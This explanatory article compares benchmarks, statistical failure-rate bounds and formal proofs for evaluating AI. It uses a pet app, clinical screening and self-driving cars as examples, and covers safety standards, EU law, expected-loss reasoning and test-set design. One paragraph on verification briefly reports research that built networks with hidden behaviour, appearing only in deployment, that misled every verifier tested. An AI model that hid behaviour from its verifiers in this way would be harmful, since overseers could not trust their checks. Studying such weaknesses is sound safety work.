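# Matching AI evaluation methods to the stakes: benchmarks, statistical tests and formal proof

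## What benchmarks, statistical tests and proofs can each establish

AI evaluation is the practice of measuring and predicting how an AI system behaves so that people can decide whether and how to use it. Evaluation methods vary widely, and the harm a failure would do is an obvious guide to choosing between them. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025), a survey of more than 125 research papers, gives two examples. The developer of a self-driving car looks for methods that give robust guarantees, while someone releasing an image classifier for pets would more likely rely on its score on a benchmark of representative images (a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule).

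Burden and colleagues offer no data on how either developer actually decides. The example is also ambiguous, because "guarantee" can mean a mathematical proof that something never happens or a statistical bound on how often it happens. Each requires different assumptions and justifies different claims. An evaluator can conclude from a benchmark that a system "scored 96% on these items", from a statistical test that "its failure rate is below r with 95% confidence", and from a proof that "no input in this set breaks this rule".

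The harm a neural network's mistakes can do depends on how it is used. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large number of numerical weights, which its developers set by training it on examples. Networks that label images use much the same mathematics whether they sort pet photos in a phone app, screen photographs of the retina for disease in a clinic, or detect pedestrians so that a car can brake. In the app, a mistake may put a photo of a dog among the cats. In the clinic, where the network's output determines which patients see a specialist, a mistake may send a patient home with an untreated disease. In the car, a mistake may lead to a pedestrian being run over.

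### A score on fixed items

For the pet app, the benchmark might be 1,000 photos labelled by people and scored by accuracy, the share of photos on which the network agrees with the human label. If it agrees on 960, it scored 96% on these photos. That claim assumes little more than that the labels and the count are correct. The benchmark is also useful for comparing systems. Because every system faces the same test, evaluators can attribute differences in score to the systems themselves, as Burden and colleagues explain.

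To use the results on those 1,000 photos to predict how well the app will sort the photos users take next year, the evaluator has to assume that the test photos represent them, and that the developer neither trained the network on the test photos nor tuned it to them over many attempts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST applied the distinction to 22 large language models on three common benchmarks. The margins of error were wider for generalized accuracy because they have to allow for chance in which questions the benchmark's makers picked. Some pairs of models may therefore differ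 significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a ranking that is correct for the benchmark's own questions may still give little reason to prefer the top model.

A benchmark's scoring rule matters as much as its items. If 40 of 1,000 retinal photographs show disease, a program that calls every eye healthy scores 96% for accuracy but finds no patients with disease. An evaluator of the clinic's system would therefore want separate figures for diseased and healthy eyes.

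Burden and colleagues describe benchmarks as tools for comparing systems and tracking progress, but the deployer in their pet-app example uses one to decide when the system is ready, by comparing measured performance with a threshold. A draft international standard on statistical methods for neural networks, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025), requires evaluators to fix such thresholds before the assessment. This seems right, because a team that has already seen its score and has a launch date can usually find reasons why the score is good enough.

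### A bound on how often it fails

Statistical testing estimates or bounds a failure rate from a sample of trials, with a stated confidence. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use, which is a photo for the pet app, a patient for the clinic, and a mile or an hour for the car.

The same 1,000 pet photos can support a claim of this kind if they are a random sample of the photos users actually take. The network got 40 wrong, an observed failure rate of 4%. The true rate over all such photos could be somewhat higher, but the standard exact calculation for random samples lets the evaluator say with 95% confidence that it is below about 5.2%.

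What the 95% refers to is easy to get wrong. Write p for the true failure rate, which is fixed and unknown, and U for the bound that the evaluator computes from the sample. The method ensures that

P(U ≥ p) ≥ 0.95,

where the probability is over the random draw of the sample. If many evaluators each drew a fresh sample and computed a bound, at least 95 in 100 of them could expect to have a bound that holds. The unlucky ones have no way of seeing from their own results that they are unlucky.

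The formula does not account for an unrepresentative sample. It also usually treats the trials as independent, which is a reasonable approximation for pet photos from different users but a poor one for consecutive frames of video from a car. If the network misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian a thirtieth of a second later, so 1,000 frames of one street crossing provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent trials.

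Another assumption is that conditions stay the same. A system's operating conditions are the places, weather, users and inputs for which it is approved. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was tested on and those it receives in use. The clearest shifts take a system outside its approved conditions. In an example from ISO's draft, a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany is used by speakers from Austria. The equivalent might be a new model of retinal camera for the clinic, or the first snowfall for the car.

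Performance can also change when the mix of inputs changes, even if every input is of a familiar kind. ISO's draft describes a system intended for users who are half men and half women that then serves a group that is 80% men. In the pet example, suppose the network is right on 99% of dogs and 93% of cats. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it scores 96%. Among users who submit four cat photos for every dog photo, it is right 94.2% of the time (0.8 × 93 + 0.2 × 99). The network is the same, but its failure rate is now 5.8%, above the 5.2% bound that the evaluator had honestly computed.

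For reasons like these, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) treats evaluation results as time-bound. The environment changes, and some systems keep learning after release. A statistical claim about the pet app or the car is best read as applying to the time of the test.

### A proof that covers every input in a set

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a specification for every input in a defined set. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. In symbols, with f for the system, D for the set of inputs and P for the property that the specification demands:

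for all x in D, f(x) satisfies P.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure for formal verification. The engineer supplies a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. The verifier, a program that searches for a proof, then outputs yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a concrete run in which the property fails.

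A proof gives a different kind of knowledge from a failure rate. It establishes that the property holds for every input in D, however rare or strange, whereas a system that has passed a thousand tests may still fail on the next input. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true. According to ISO's draft, statistical methods are not sound in this sense, though they can be applied across the whole input space and find counterexamples there. A proof does not help an evaluator judge how often the system will meet inputs outside D.

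For an image classifier, D is typically the set of all images that differ from one given photo by no more than a small amount at any pixel, and P is typically that the label stays the same. For the car, a proof might establish that no faint change to a particular picture of a pedestrian at dusk makes the network stop detecting the pedestrian. Verifiers do this by calculating with whole ranges of pixel values at once. The proof covers only images close to one picture, and it shows that the label is stable, not that it is correct. If the network labelled the pedestrian as a lamp post in the original picture, the same proof would establish that it does so throughout D.

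People care most about whether the network recognises every pedestrian, but this can't be proved because nobody knows how to write a formula that picks out the arrangements of pixels that show a person. Seshia and colleagues discuss this problem for a module that tells humans from other objects. They suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from any object while moving, which needs no definition of what a pedestrian looks like. This seems meant to get around the difficulty, and partly it does. But the car learns where objects are from its sensors and its network, so a proof about its braking has to assume that they detect the pedestrian. Testing is needed to estimate how often that assumption holds.

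The environment is also hard to model. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the variables that matter to a car in rush-hour city traffic. Engineers can allow for uncertainty by letting the modelled traffic do almost anything, but then the verifier reports so many failures that could never occur on a road that its results are useless. If they restrict the model too far, the proof covers only traffic that is more predictable than real traffic.

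Finally, a proof is about a model of the system, which may differ from the system that runs. Verifiers analyse networks using exact arithmetic, but computers round their calculations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used this difference to build networks with hidden behaviour that appears only in the deployed version, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. Conventional software has a milder version of the problem. The operating-system kernel seL4, the core program that controls a computer's hardware, has one of the most thorough proofs in existence, but its developers acknowledge in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* that faults may remain in certain low-level parts, which they review by hand.

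How far proof can reach also depends on size. NIST's 2025 outline describes formal verification of large models as "not generally achievable".

### What researchers publish and what companies do

Burden and colleagues sorted their papers by the goals, methods and professional cultures behind them, and arrived at six kinds of evaluation.

| Kind of evaluation | What evaluators do | Papers | Share |
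|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Score systems on standard items and compare them | 72 | 57% |
| Evals | Look for unsafe behaviour, often by attacking the system | 13 | 10% |
| Construct-oriented | Infer an underlying ability from a pattern of responses | 15 | 12% |
| Exploratory | Test a hypothesis about how a system arrives at its behaviour | 18 | 14% |
| Real-world impact | Measure what changes when people use the system | 4 | 3.2% |
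| Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | Seek bounds or guarantees on safety and reliability | 10 | 7.9% |

The counts add up to more than the number of papers because a few papers belong to more than one kind.

The TEVV papers in the last row share the aim of assurance, which Burden and colleagues say evaluators may pursue "either using empirical methods or formal proofs". The published counts do not separate proofs from tests, so the row does not show what share of papers prove something. Some TEVV evaluations take place while a system is in operation, and one of the two papers that Burden and colleagues single out as typical concerns assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is fit for its purpose.

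The vocabulary makes the confusion worse, because neither "verification" nor "validation" implies a proof. In the standards literature, "verification" on its own means confirming with objective evidence, such as a test report, that a system meets its stated requirements. "Validation" means confirming that it serves its intended use. The terminology is also unsettled. When NIST released its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), it asked the public how to define "test", "evaluation", "verification" and "validation".

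The survey covers papers, which Burden and colleagues chose for variety, mostly from the last five years. They acknowledge that the field's interest in language models may have inflated the benchmarking count. A carmaker's test records and an app developer's pre-launch checks rarely become papers, so the 57% and the 7.9% are weak evidence about how companies release products.

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which draws on expert case studies of eight fields, reports that civil aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals all rely on strict testing before release. Such regimes give strong assurance but are expensive and slow to adapt. Because failures in these fields can kill people, their reliance on testing complicates the idea that high stakes call for proof and low stakes for benchmarks.

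Burden and colleagues think that evaluators can and should combine methods, but found that researchers seldom do so outside work on general-purpose AI. An earlier ISO technical report (2021) on the robustness of neural networks says that combining methods is normal practice. It groups the methods slightly differently, as statistical, formal and empirical, and places benchmarking with field trials in the empirical group. It treats each method as a partial indicator. Both accounts may be right, since researchers can publish work on a single method while engineers have to release a whole product.

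## Turning the consequences of failure into a target

Before evaluators can test whether a car is safe enough, someone has to decide how safe that is. They need to know more than that the stakes are high, because the stakes include how bad a failure is, how often it can occur, whether anyone can undo it and who bears it. A common starting point is to define risk as harm multiplied by probability and aim to keep it below a chosen tolerance. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US research agenda for engineers who build machine learning into physical systems, takes this approach. Carmakers, aviation authorities and lawmakers have each had to turn this idea into something people can check.

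### Grading a braking failure

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it list the ways a system could malfunction, work out what danger each malfunction creates, and grade the danger on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
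- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3, with C3 meaning that the people involved could hardly avoid the harm by reacting in time.

A fault in the electronics of a hydraulic braking system can leave a car with too little braking force. Engineers consider such a fault in many driving situations, including hard braking at 40 to 100 km/h in heavy traffic with a few pedestrians nearby. A collision could kill someone, so the severity is S3. Situations like this can make up more than a tenth of driving time, so the exposure is E4. Without enough braking force, the driver has few other ways to avoid the crash, so the controllability is C3.

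A table in the standard converts the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. Ordinary quality management is enough for anything below A. If no class is zero, the table is equivalent to adding the class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. The braking fault scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which makes it ASIL D, the most demanding grade. If each step on a scale represents a roughly tenfold increase, adding the class numbers corresponds to multiplying the quantities they represent, so the grade is roughly a logarithm of the risk.

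The grade depends on more than severity. A fault that lets the car slide sideways during a violent swerve at over 100 km/h could also kill, and is just as hard to control. But drivers seldom swerve like that (E2), so the scores for this situation total 8, which gives a B. If a danger gets different grades in different situations, engineers keep the highest.

The grades depend on judgement. Two analysts who studied unintended acceleration caused by a brake system agreed on severity and exposure, but disagreed about whether a driver could normally control the car on a bend at over 100 km/h. One chose C2 and the other C3, and a one-class difference is enough to change the grade.

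Self-driving cars make controllability harder to judge. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains that the term means control by the driver, not the vehicle's electronics. A fault that totals 9 because drivers can normally cope with it (C2) would total 10 in a car without a driver. The standard's definition also counts the reactions of passengers and bystanders, but a pedestrian may not be able to get out of the way in time.

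ISO 26262 is also limited to malfunctions. If a network runs exactly as its developers built it but fails to recognise a pedestrian, it has not malfunctioned in this sense, so engineers turn to a companion standard, ISO 21448.

### Failure rates and rigour

The car industry adapted ISO 26262 from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related industrial electronics. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), which Electronic Design calls one-dimensional because they involve only the probability of failure. The range of failure probabilities for each level depends on whether a system works continuously or acts only when something goes wrong, as an emergency shut-off valve does.

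| Level | Continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | Occasional use: chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

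Aviation authorities set a target at the strict end of this range. For large passenger aircraft, each failure that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people should occur, on average, no more than about once in a billion flight hours. This figure is partly based on how safe flying already was. Airliners had been suffering about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's systems, which is one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, a number chosen as a convenient guess, and gave each an equal share of that rate.

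Nobody can confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing, since that would take billions of hours without a failure. For hardware, engineers instead calculate the rate by measuring how often components wear out and combining the results. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in ten billion.

This calculation doesn't work for software. A program doesn't wear out, and a programming mistake is present in every copy from the start, so two channels running the same program would fail together. The standards therefore prescribe how rigorously developers must work. At ASIL D, the car industry's highest grade, ISO 26262 has a numerical target for random hardware failures (fewer than one in 100 million hours) but none for software. For software it lists methods of design, review and testing, and recommends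 the demanding ones more strongly as the grade rises. Even at ASIL D, it gives formal verification only the weaker of its two degrees of recommendation, so it doesn't require a proof.

The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows what failure rate a given amount of rigour achieves. Engineers have decades of experience with conventional software developed this way, but much less with neural networks. Many of the methods also assume that a reviewer can trace each piece of code to a written requirement. The National Academies point out that training data in effect specify a machine-learning component, which leaves a reviewer little to trace.

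### What the law counts as high risk

Lawmakers usually classify systems by what people use them for, without estimating how often the systems fail. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists the law's four risk levels as unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk.

A system can be high-risk because its use is on a list. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit and benefits), law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Software that filters job applications is therefore high-risk, even though its mistakes would score S0 on a severity scale that counts only injuries. The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies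 to systems that profile people.

Product-safety law provides the other route. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must be assessed by an outside body. This very probably includes the clinic's retinal screening network, which is a medical device. It also includes the car's network. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives lane assistance as an example of a safety component, even if the carmaker offers it only to make driving more pleasant, because a malfunction could steer the car into a collision. The pet app fits none of these categories.

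The car's high-risk label has little direct effect, however, because cars already have their own approval system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* places motor vehicles in its Section B, and for products in that section the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies only a few of the Act's articles. EU authorities must instead take the Act's requirements into account when they write rules for AI in vehicles. The Act's accuracy duty therefore applies directly to the clinic's network but not to the car's, even though the car's failures could kill more people.

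The accuracy duty is loose and sets no numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use, and the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal analysis by Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), also identifies shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

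Technical standards were supposed to supply the detail, and a developer who follows one would be legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Partly because of this delay, the EU in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until more standards appear, developers who want to prepare must choose their own thresholds and defend them.

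The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. In its 2023 guidance on device software, the FDA asks for fuller documentation where a failure would carry a probable risk of death or serious injury, and developers have to judge this risk without counting any safeguards they have added. Like an ASIL, this judgment determines how much evidence the developer must produce, but it doesn't set a limit on how many diseased eyes the clinic's network may miss.

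### How much evaluation is worth paying for

Economists judge an evaluation by its effect on the decision it informs. Their rule is to keep evaluating as long as the expected loss that further evaluation would avoid exceeds its cost. An evaluation avoids a loss only if its result changes what someone does. If a developer will release the system whatever the result, the test has no value for that decision, however high the stakes.

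Suppose that a developer plans to release a network, but would hold it back for a year if one more test went badly. Write q for the probability that the network has a serious fault, d for the probability that the test detects such a fault, and L for the loss if the developer releases a faulty network. The test may also raise a false alarm about a sound network, with probability f, and holding back a sound network for a year costs B. The test is then worth

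V = q × d × L − (1 − q) × f × B,

and the developer should run it if it costs less than V.

The table applies this to the three uses of an image classifier, with hypothetical numbers. In each case q is 10%, d is 80% and f is 5%, so on average the test avoids 0.08 × L and loses 0.045 × B through false alarms.

| | Pet app | Clinic | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in a year | 10 million photos | 100,000 patients, 4,000 of them with disease | 100 million miles |
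| Extra failures if the network is faulty | 500,000 wrong labels | 200 missed cases | 5 deaths |
| Loss per failure | $0.01 | $50,000 | $10 million |
| Loss from releasing a faulty network (L) | $5,000 | $10 million | $50 million |
| Cost of holding back a sound network (B) | $2,000 | $2 million | $20 million |
| Expected loss avoided | $400 | $800,000 | $4 million |
| Expected cost of false alarms | $90 | $90,000 | $900,000 |
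| Most that the test is worth | $310 | $710,000 | $3.1 million |

Given these figures, the pet app's developer might pay someone to label a few hundred more photos. The clinic could justify a trial with real patients, and the car company could justify a substantial programme of road tests.

The rule limits spending on any method according to how likely that method is to detect the fault in question. Suppose engineers worry that the car's network misses pedestrians in snow. A proof that faint pixel changes don't alter the network's output on a set of summer pictures might have a 2% chance of exposing that fault. The proof would avoid an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.02 × $50 million, or $100,000, so it wouldn't be worth buying if it cost more, even though lives are at stake. A proof that the car's software always passes on a braking command might be well worth its cost if engineers had reason to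 suspect a fault there.

Evaluators also need a pass mark, which they can calculate from similar figures. If the clinic's managers will accept at most 400 missed cases a year among 4,000 diseased patients, the network must detect at least 90% of these cases. In general, the highest acceptable failure rate is the number of failures people will tolerate divided by the number of uses.

A single rate can hide differences in harm, though. The National Academies recommend that test sets for safety-critical systems divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would then try to keep the risk below the tolerance for a whole range of possible mixes of scenarios. Writing wᵢ for the share of scenario i, pᵢ for the failure rate in it and hᵢ for the harm per failure, the requirement is

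w₁p₁h₁ + w₂p₂h₂ + … ≤ T for every mix in the range,

where T is the tolerance.

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the clinic's network misses 5% of early cases, at a cost of $20,000 per miss, and 2% of advanced cases, at $200,000 per miss. If 90% of diseased patients are at an early stage, the network misses 4.7% of diseased patients, and the expected harm is $1,300 per diseased patient. At a clinic where half the cases are advanced, it misses only 3.5%, but the expected harm rises to $2,500. An evaluator who looked only at the miss rate would conclude that the network did better at the second clinic.

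### Where the expected-loss rule is weak

The rule can lead to conclusions that many people would reject. Suppose the car's network passes its test, which lowers the probability of a serious fault from 10% to about 2.3%. The company then considers an equally good, independent second test. If the network failed this one, the probability of a fault would rise to about 27%. Releasing the car would then cost $13.6 million on average and holding it back $14.6 million, so the company would release it anyway. By the rule, the second test is worthless, and a company that ran it and got a bad result should still release the car, with more than a one-in-four chance of causing five extra deaths a year.

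One problem is that the calculation treats deaths like any other loss. The pet app's developer can release early, wait for complaints and re-sort the photos later, so much of the evaluation can take place after release. If the clinic relies on patients' outcomes to reveal a fault, some patients may have lost their sight by the time it finds one. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AI agents, which are programs that take actions for a user. A filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but it can't take back an email or a payment that an agent has already sent.

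An economist can adjust the rule by giving some value to waiting, since a company can still release the car next year if it waits, but can't undo any deaths if it releases the car now. This raises the amount worth spending before release. The adjustment doesn't help people who think it is wrong to put any price on a death.

Another problem is that the rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. The car's passengers chose to ride in it and its makers profit from it, but pedestrians bear some of the risk without doing either. One remedy is to cap the risk to each person, whatever the total benefit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace dangers, has long treated a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that workers should have to tolerate, and 1 in 10,000 as the most for members of the public exposed to risks that others impose.

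The result also depends on whose losses go into the formula. Suppose the car company expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm, $10 million instead of $50 million, but bears the full cost of delay. After a failed first test, the probability of a fault would be 64%. Releasing the car would cost the company $6.4 million on average, and holding it back would cost $7.2 million. The company would therefore release the car whatever the test showed, so by its own reckoning it would have no reason to run the test. This is a good argument for having someone other than the developer set the requirement.

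The rule is also hard to apply to small errors that a system repeats millions of times. The total loss depends heavily on the cost of each error, a tiny number that nobody knows well. If a wrong label costs the pet app's users ten cents instead of one, the loss goes from $5,000 to $50,000.

The total also doesn't show how the errors are distributed among people. Software that wrongly rejects 1% of five million job applications makes 50,000 errors. If these were random, each applicant would occasionally lose one chance among many. But the same software tends to repeat its mistakes, so it may reject the same people at every employer that uses it. The harm to each of them is much greater than the harm of one rejection multiplied by the number of applications they make.

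Even aviation's target can look weak when a system is used for enough hours. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, or 100 billion hours at an average of 30 miles per hour. If every car had a fault that caused a fatal crash once in a billion hours, the fault would cause about 100 fatal crashes a year.

### Better than a human driver, or below a fixed limit

None of these calculations determines how much harm is tolerable. For self-driving cars, the main dispute is whether to judge them against human drivers or a fixed limit.

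Supporters of the human comparison want to allow a self-driving car on the road once it does less harm than the driving it replaces. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter standard by comparing the cars with "careful and competent human drivers". Supporters mainly argue that people will travel anyway. If human drivers would kill 100 people a year on certain trips and self-driving cars would kill 80, a regulator who waits for cars that would kill 10 allows 20 avoidable deaths each year. Early release may also bring safer cars sooner, because developers learn from the miles their cars drive.

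Critics reply that the result depends on which humans are in the comparison. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and old cars without automatic braking. A self-driving car could beat that average and still be more dangerous than the sober driver in a new car whom it replaces. Human drivers also make most of their mistakes independently, whereas a faulty software update could affect thousands of cars on the same day. And a lower total may hide a shift in who gets hurt. If deaths inside cars fell from 80 to 40 while pedestrian deaths rose by 50%, from 20 to 30, the total would still fall from 100 to 70.

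A fixed limit avoids the argument over which drivers to compare, and evaluators can specify it before testing starts. The EU's 2022 rules for automated vehicles suggested an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles. At 30 miles per hour, that is between three and four deaths per ten million hours, so the EU figure is considerably stricter than the American average.

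But a fixed limit still depends partly on human driving. The EU figure comes from existing road accident data, much as aviation regulators based theirs on past air accidents. A limit much stricter than human driving causes the delay that supporters of comparison with human drivers complain about. Where people drive exceptionally well, the same limit could allow cars that make the roads more dangerous.

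For the total number of deaths, comparison with human drivers seems the better test, because people would keep driving if self-driving cars weren't used. Most objections to it are reasons to choose the comparison carefully, for instance by using sober drivers in recent cars on the same roads. But to answer the objection about pedestrians, it makes sense to require separately that their risk does not rise, because fewer total deaths don't justify imposing more danger on people who get nothing from the car.

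For both kinds of target, evaluators must estimate how often the car causes deaths or injuries. For the human comparison, they must also estimate how often human drivers do so under matching conditions, so the result is subject to the uncertainty in both estimates.

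## Deciding from a benchmark whether a low-stakes classifier is ready

The pet app's developer has a much easier job than the car company. A wrong label costs about a cent, so the developer mainly needs to know how often the app sorts ordinary photos correctly. The developer can learn most of this by testing the app on a few thousand photos, and the rest from a cautious launch.

### Building the test set

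"Sort pet photos" is too vague to test. The developer has to decide how the app should handle photos of a toy cat, a wolf, a dog and a cat together, or no animal at all. Suppose the app must answer "dog", "cat", "both" or "neither", with toys and wolves counted as "neither".

Some mistakes do more harm than others. Labelling a dog as a cat is a nuisance, but labelling a child as a dog could upset a family and embarrass the company. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends listing failures that are unacceptable however good the overall score is. If one turns up in testing, the developer has to fix it and test again. A random sample of pet photos may contain few children, so this check needs a separate set of photos of children. Even if the classifier makes no mistakes on 2,000 of them, its error rate on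 such photos could still be about 1 in 670.

The photos in the main test set should come from real use. Pictures on the web tend to be sharp and well lit, with the animal in the middle, while many photos on people's phones are blurred or show a cat partly hidden under furniture. If the app has an earlier version, the developer can draw at random from recent photos that users have agreed to share. For a new app, the developer can recruit trial users to supply photos.

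It is best to take one photo per user. Ten pictures of the same black cat on the same dark sofa will often be all right or all wrong. If the test set has k photos from each user, and ρ is the correlation between the network's errors on two photos from the same user, then n photos are worth only about

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten photos per user and a correlation of 0.1, 2,000 photos are worth about 1,050.

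Two people should label each photo without seeing the network's answer, and a third can settle disagreements. Starting with a small batch helps, because the instructions will probably need changing. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled 50,000 photos from ImageNet, the best-known benchmark for image classifiers. They had hoped to finalise the instructions in advance, but kept having to revise them as questions came up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun.

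Careful labellers also make mistakes. In an earlier study that Volkov and colleagues describe, trained annotators re-examined difficult images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them. In about half of the cases, they accepted the model's answer or added it to their own. The pet app's developer could also use a model to find labelling mistakes, but it should be a different model from the one under test, or the labels will be biased towards the tested model's answers.

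Finally, the developer has to keep the test photos, and any near-copies, out of training. People often take photos in bursts, so a random split can put one frame in the training set and the next in the test set. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examines this problem in networks that classify malware from pictures of its code. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed near-duplicates. Having fewer training images could also have caused the drop, so the researchers held the test set fixed and varied the training set. Adding duplicates of training images did not restore the lost accuracy, which left copies of test images in the training set as the explanation. On one of the datasets, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. For the pet app, the simplest precaution is to put all of a user's photos in either the training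 set or the test set.

### How many photos are enough

If a network's true accuracy is p, the share of photos it gets right varies from one random sample of n photos to the next, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of samples give a score within z = 1.96 standard deviations of the truth. Setting the margin of error m equal to z standard deviations and solving for n gives

n = z²p(1 − p)/m².

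A developer who expects an accuracy of about 95% and wants to estimate it to within one percentage point needs about 1,825 photos (1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.01²). Because the formula squares the margin, estimating to within half a point takes four times as many photos (7,300), and estimating to within two points takes 457.

An accuracy estimate that is good to within a percentage point may not be enough to decide whether to launch. Suppose the developer set a threshold of 95% before seeing any results, as ISO's draft standard requires. If the network then scores 95.5% on 1,825 photos, its true accuracy could easily be above or below 95%.

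A sensible rule is to launch only if a one-sided 95% lower bound on the accuracy is above the threshold. The bound is one-sided because nobody minds if the app is better than its score. Writing p̂ for the observed accuracy, the bound is approximately

L = p̂ − 1.645 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

If the network gets 96% of 2,000 photos right, L is 95.3% and the app passes. With the same accuracy on 500 photos, L is 94.6% and the app fails. The exact calculation gives slightly lower bounds but the same decisions.

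| Photos in the test | Exact lower bound if the network scores 96% | Most mistakes it can make and still pass | Chance of passing if its true accuracy is 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 16 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 94.8% | 38 | 41% |
| 2,000 | 95.2% | 83 | 66% |
| 4,000 | 95.5% | 177 | 92% |

With 2,000 photos, the rule has about a one-in-three chance of rejecting a network that should pass. A larger test makes this error less likely, but the developer should choose the size beforehand, because adding photos until the bound exceeds 95% gives the network many chances to pass by luck.

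When a fixed threshold is hard to justify, Singapore AISI suggests comparing the system with its previous version, with people doing the same task, or with similar products. If the old app gets 93% of photos right, a new one that gets 94% right is worth having, even though it would fail a 95% threshold.

An average can also hide a group of photos on which the network does badly, so Singapore AISI recommends breaking down the results. But the groups soon become too small to measure precisely. If 100 of the 2,000 photos show black cats, the margin of error for black cats is about four percentage points. Measuring ten groups to within one point each would take 18,250 photos.

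Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If the developer makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. It therefore makes sense to set minimum scores for a few important groups in advance and treat a bad result in any other small group as a reason to collect more photos of that kind.

### Launching in stages

Scoring a network on stored photos won't expose every problem with an app. The app might turn photos sideways before passing them to the network, or take six seconds per photo on an old phone. A common precaution is to run the new network alongside the old one on the same incoming photos, but show users only the old network's answers.

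Silent running also reduces the labeling needed to compare accuracy. When the networks agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so people need to label only the photos on which they disagree. Suppose the networks disagree on 3% of photos, and that the new one is right on 60% of these, the old one on 30% and neither on 10%. The new network's accuracy is then higher by 3% × (60% − 30%), or 0.9 percentage points. The developer still needs the test set to find photos on which both networks make the same mistake.

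The next stage is to give the new network to a small, randomly chosen share of users and compare them with everyone else, for example on how often they correct a label. Suppose users correct one mistake in ten. They will then correct the labels on 0.4% of photos if the network is 96% accurate, but 0.6% if it is only 94% accurate in use. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the developer needs about 15,400 photos from each group.

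An app that handles 10 million photos a year would take eight weeks to collect about 15,000 from 1% of its users, but less than six days from 10%. A trial with 1% of users is therefore useful mainly for finding crashes and blatant failures, and the developer has to widen it to measure accuracy.

The developer should decide before each stage what results would stop the launch, and should keep the old network ready to take over. The app also needs to record which network labelled each photo. Otherwise, switching back will prevent new mistakes but leave the existing ones in users' albums.

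After the launch, people will start taking different photos and the developer will change the software. Singapore AISI recommends keeping a set of tests to rerun and agreeing in advance what would trigger a reassessment. The pet app's developer could also label 500 random photos each month to estimate accuracy to within about two percentage points, without relying on users to notice mistakes.

### What happens to a score on new photos

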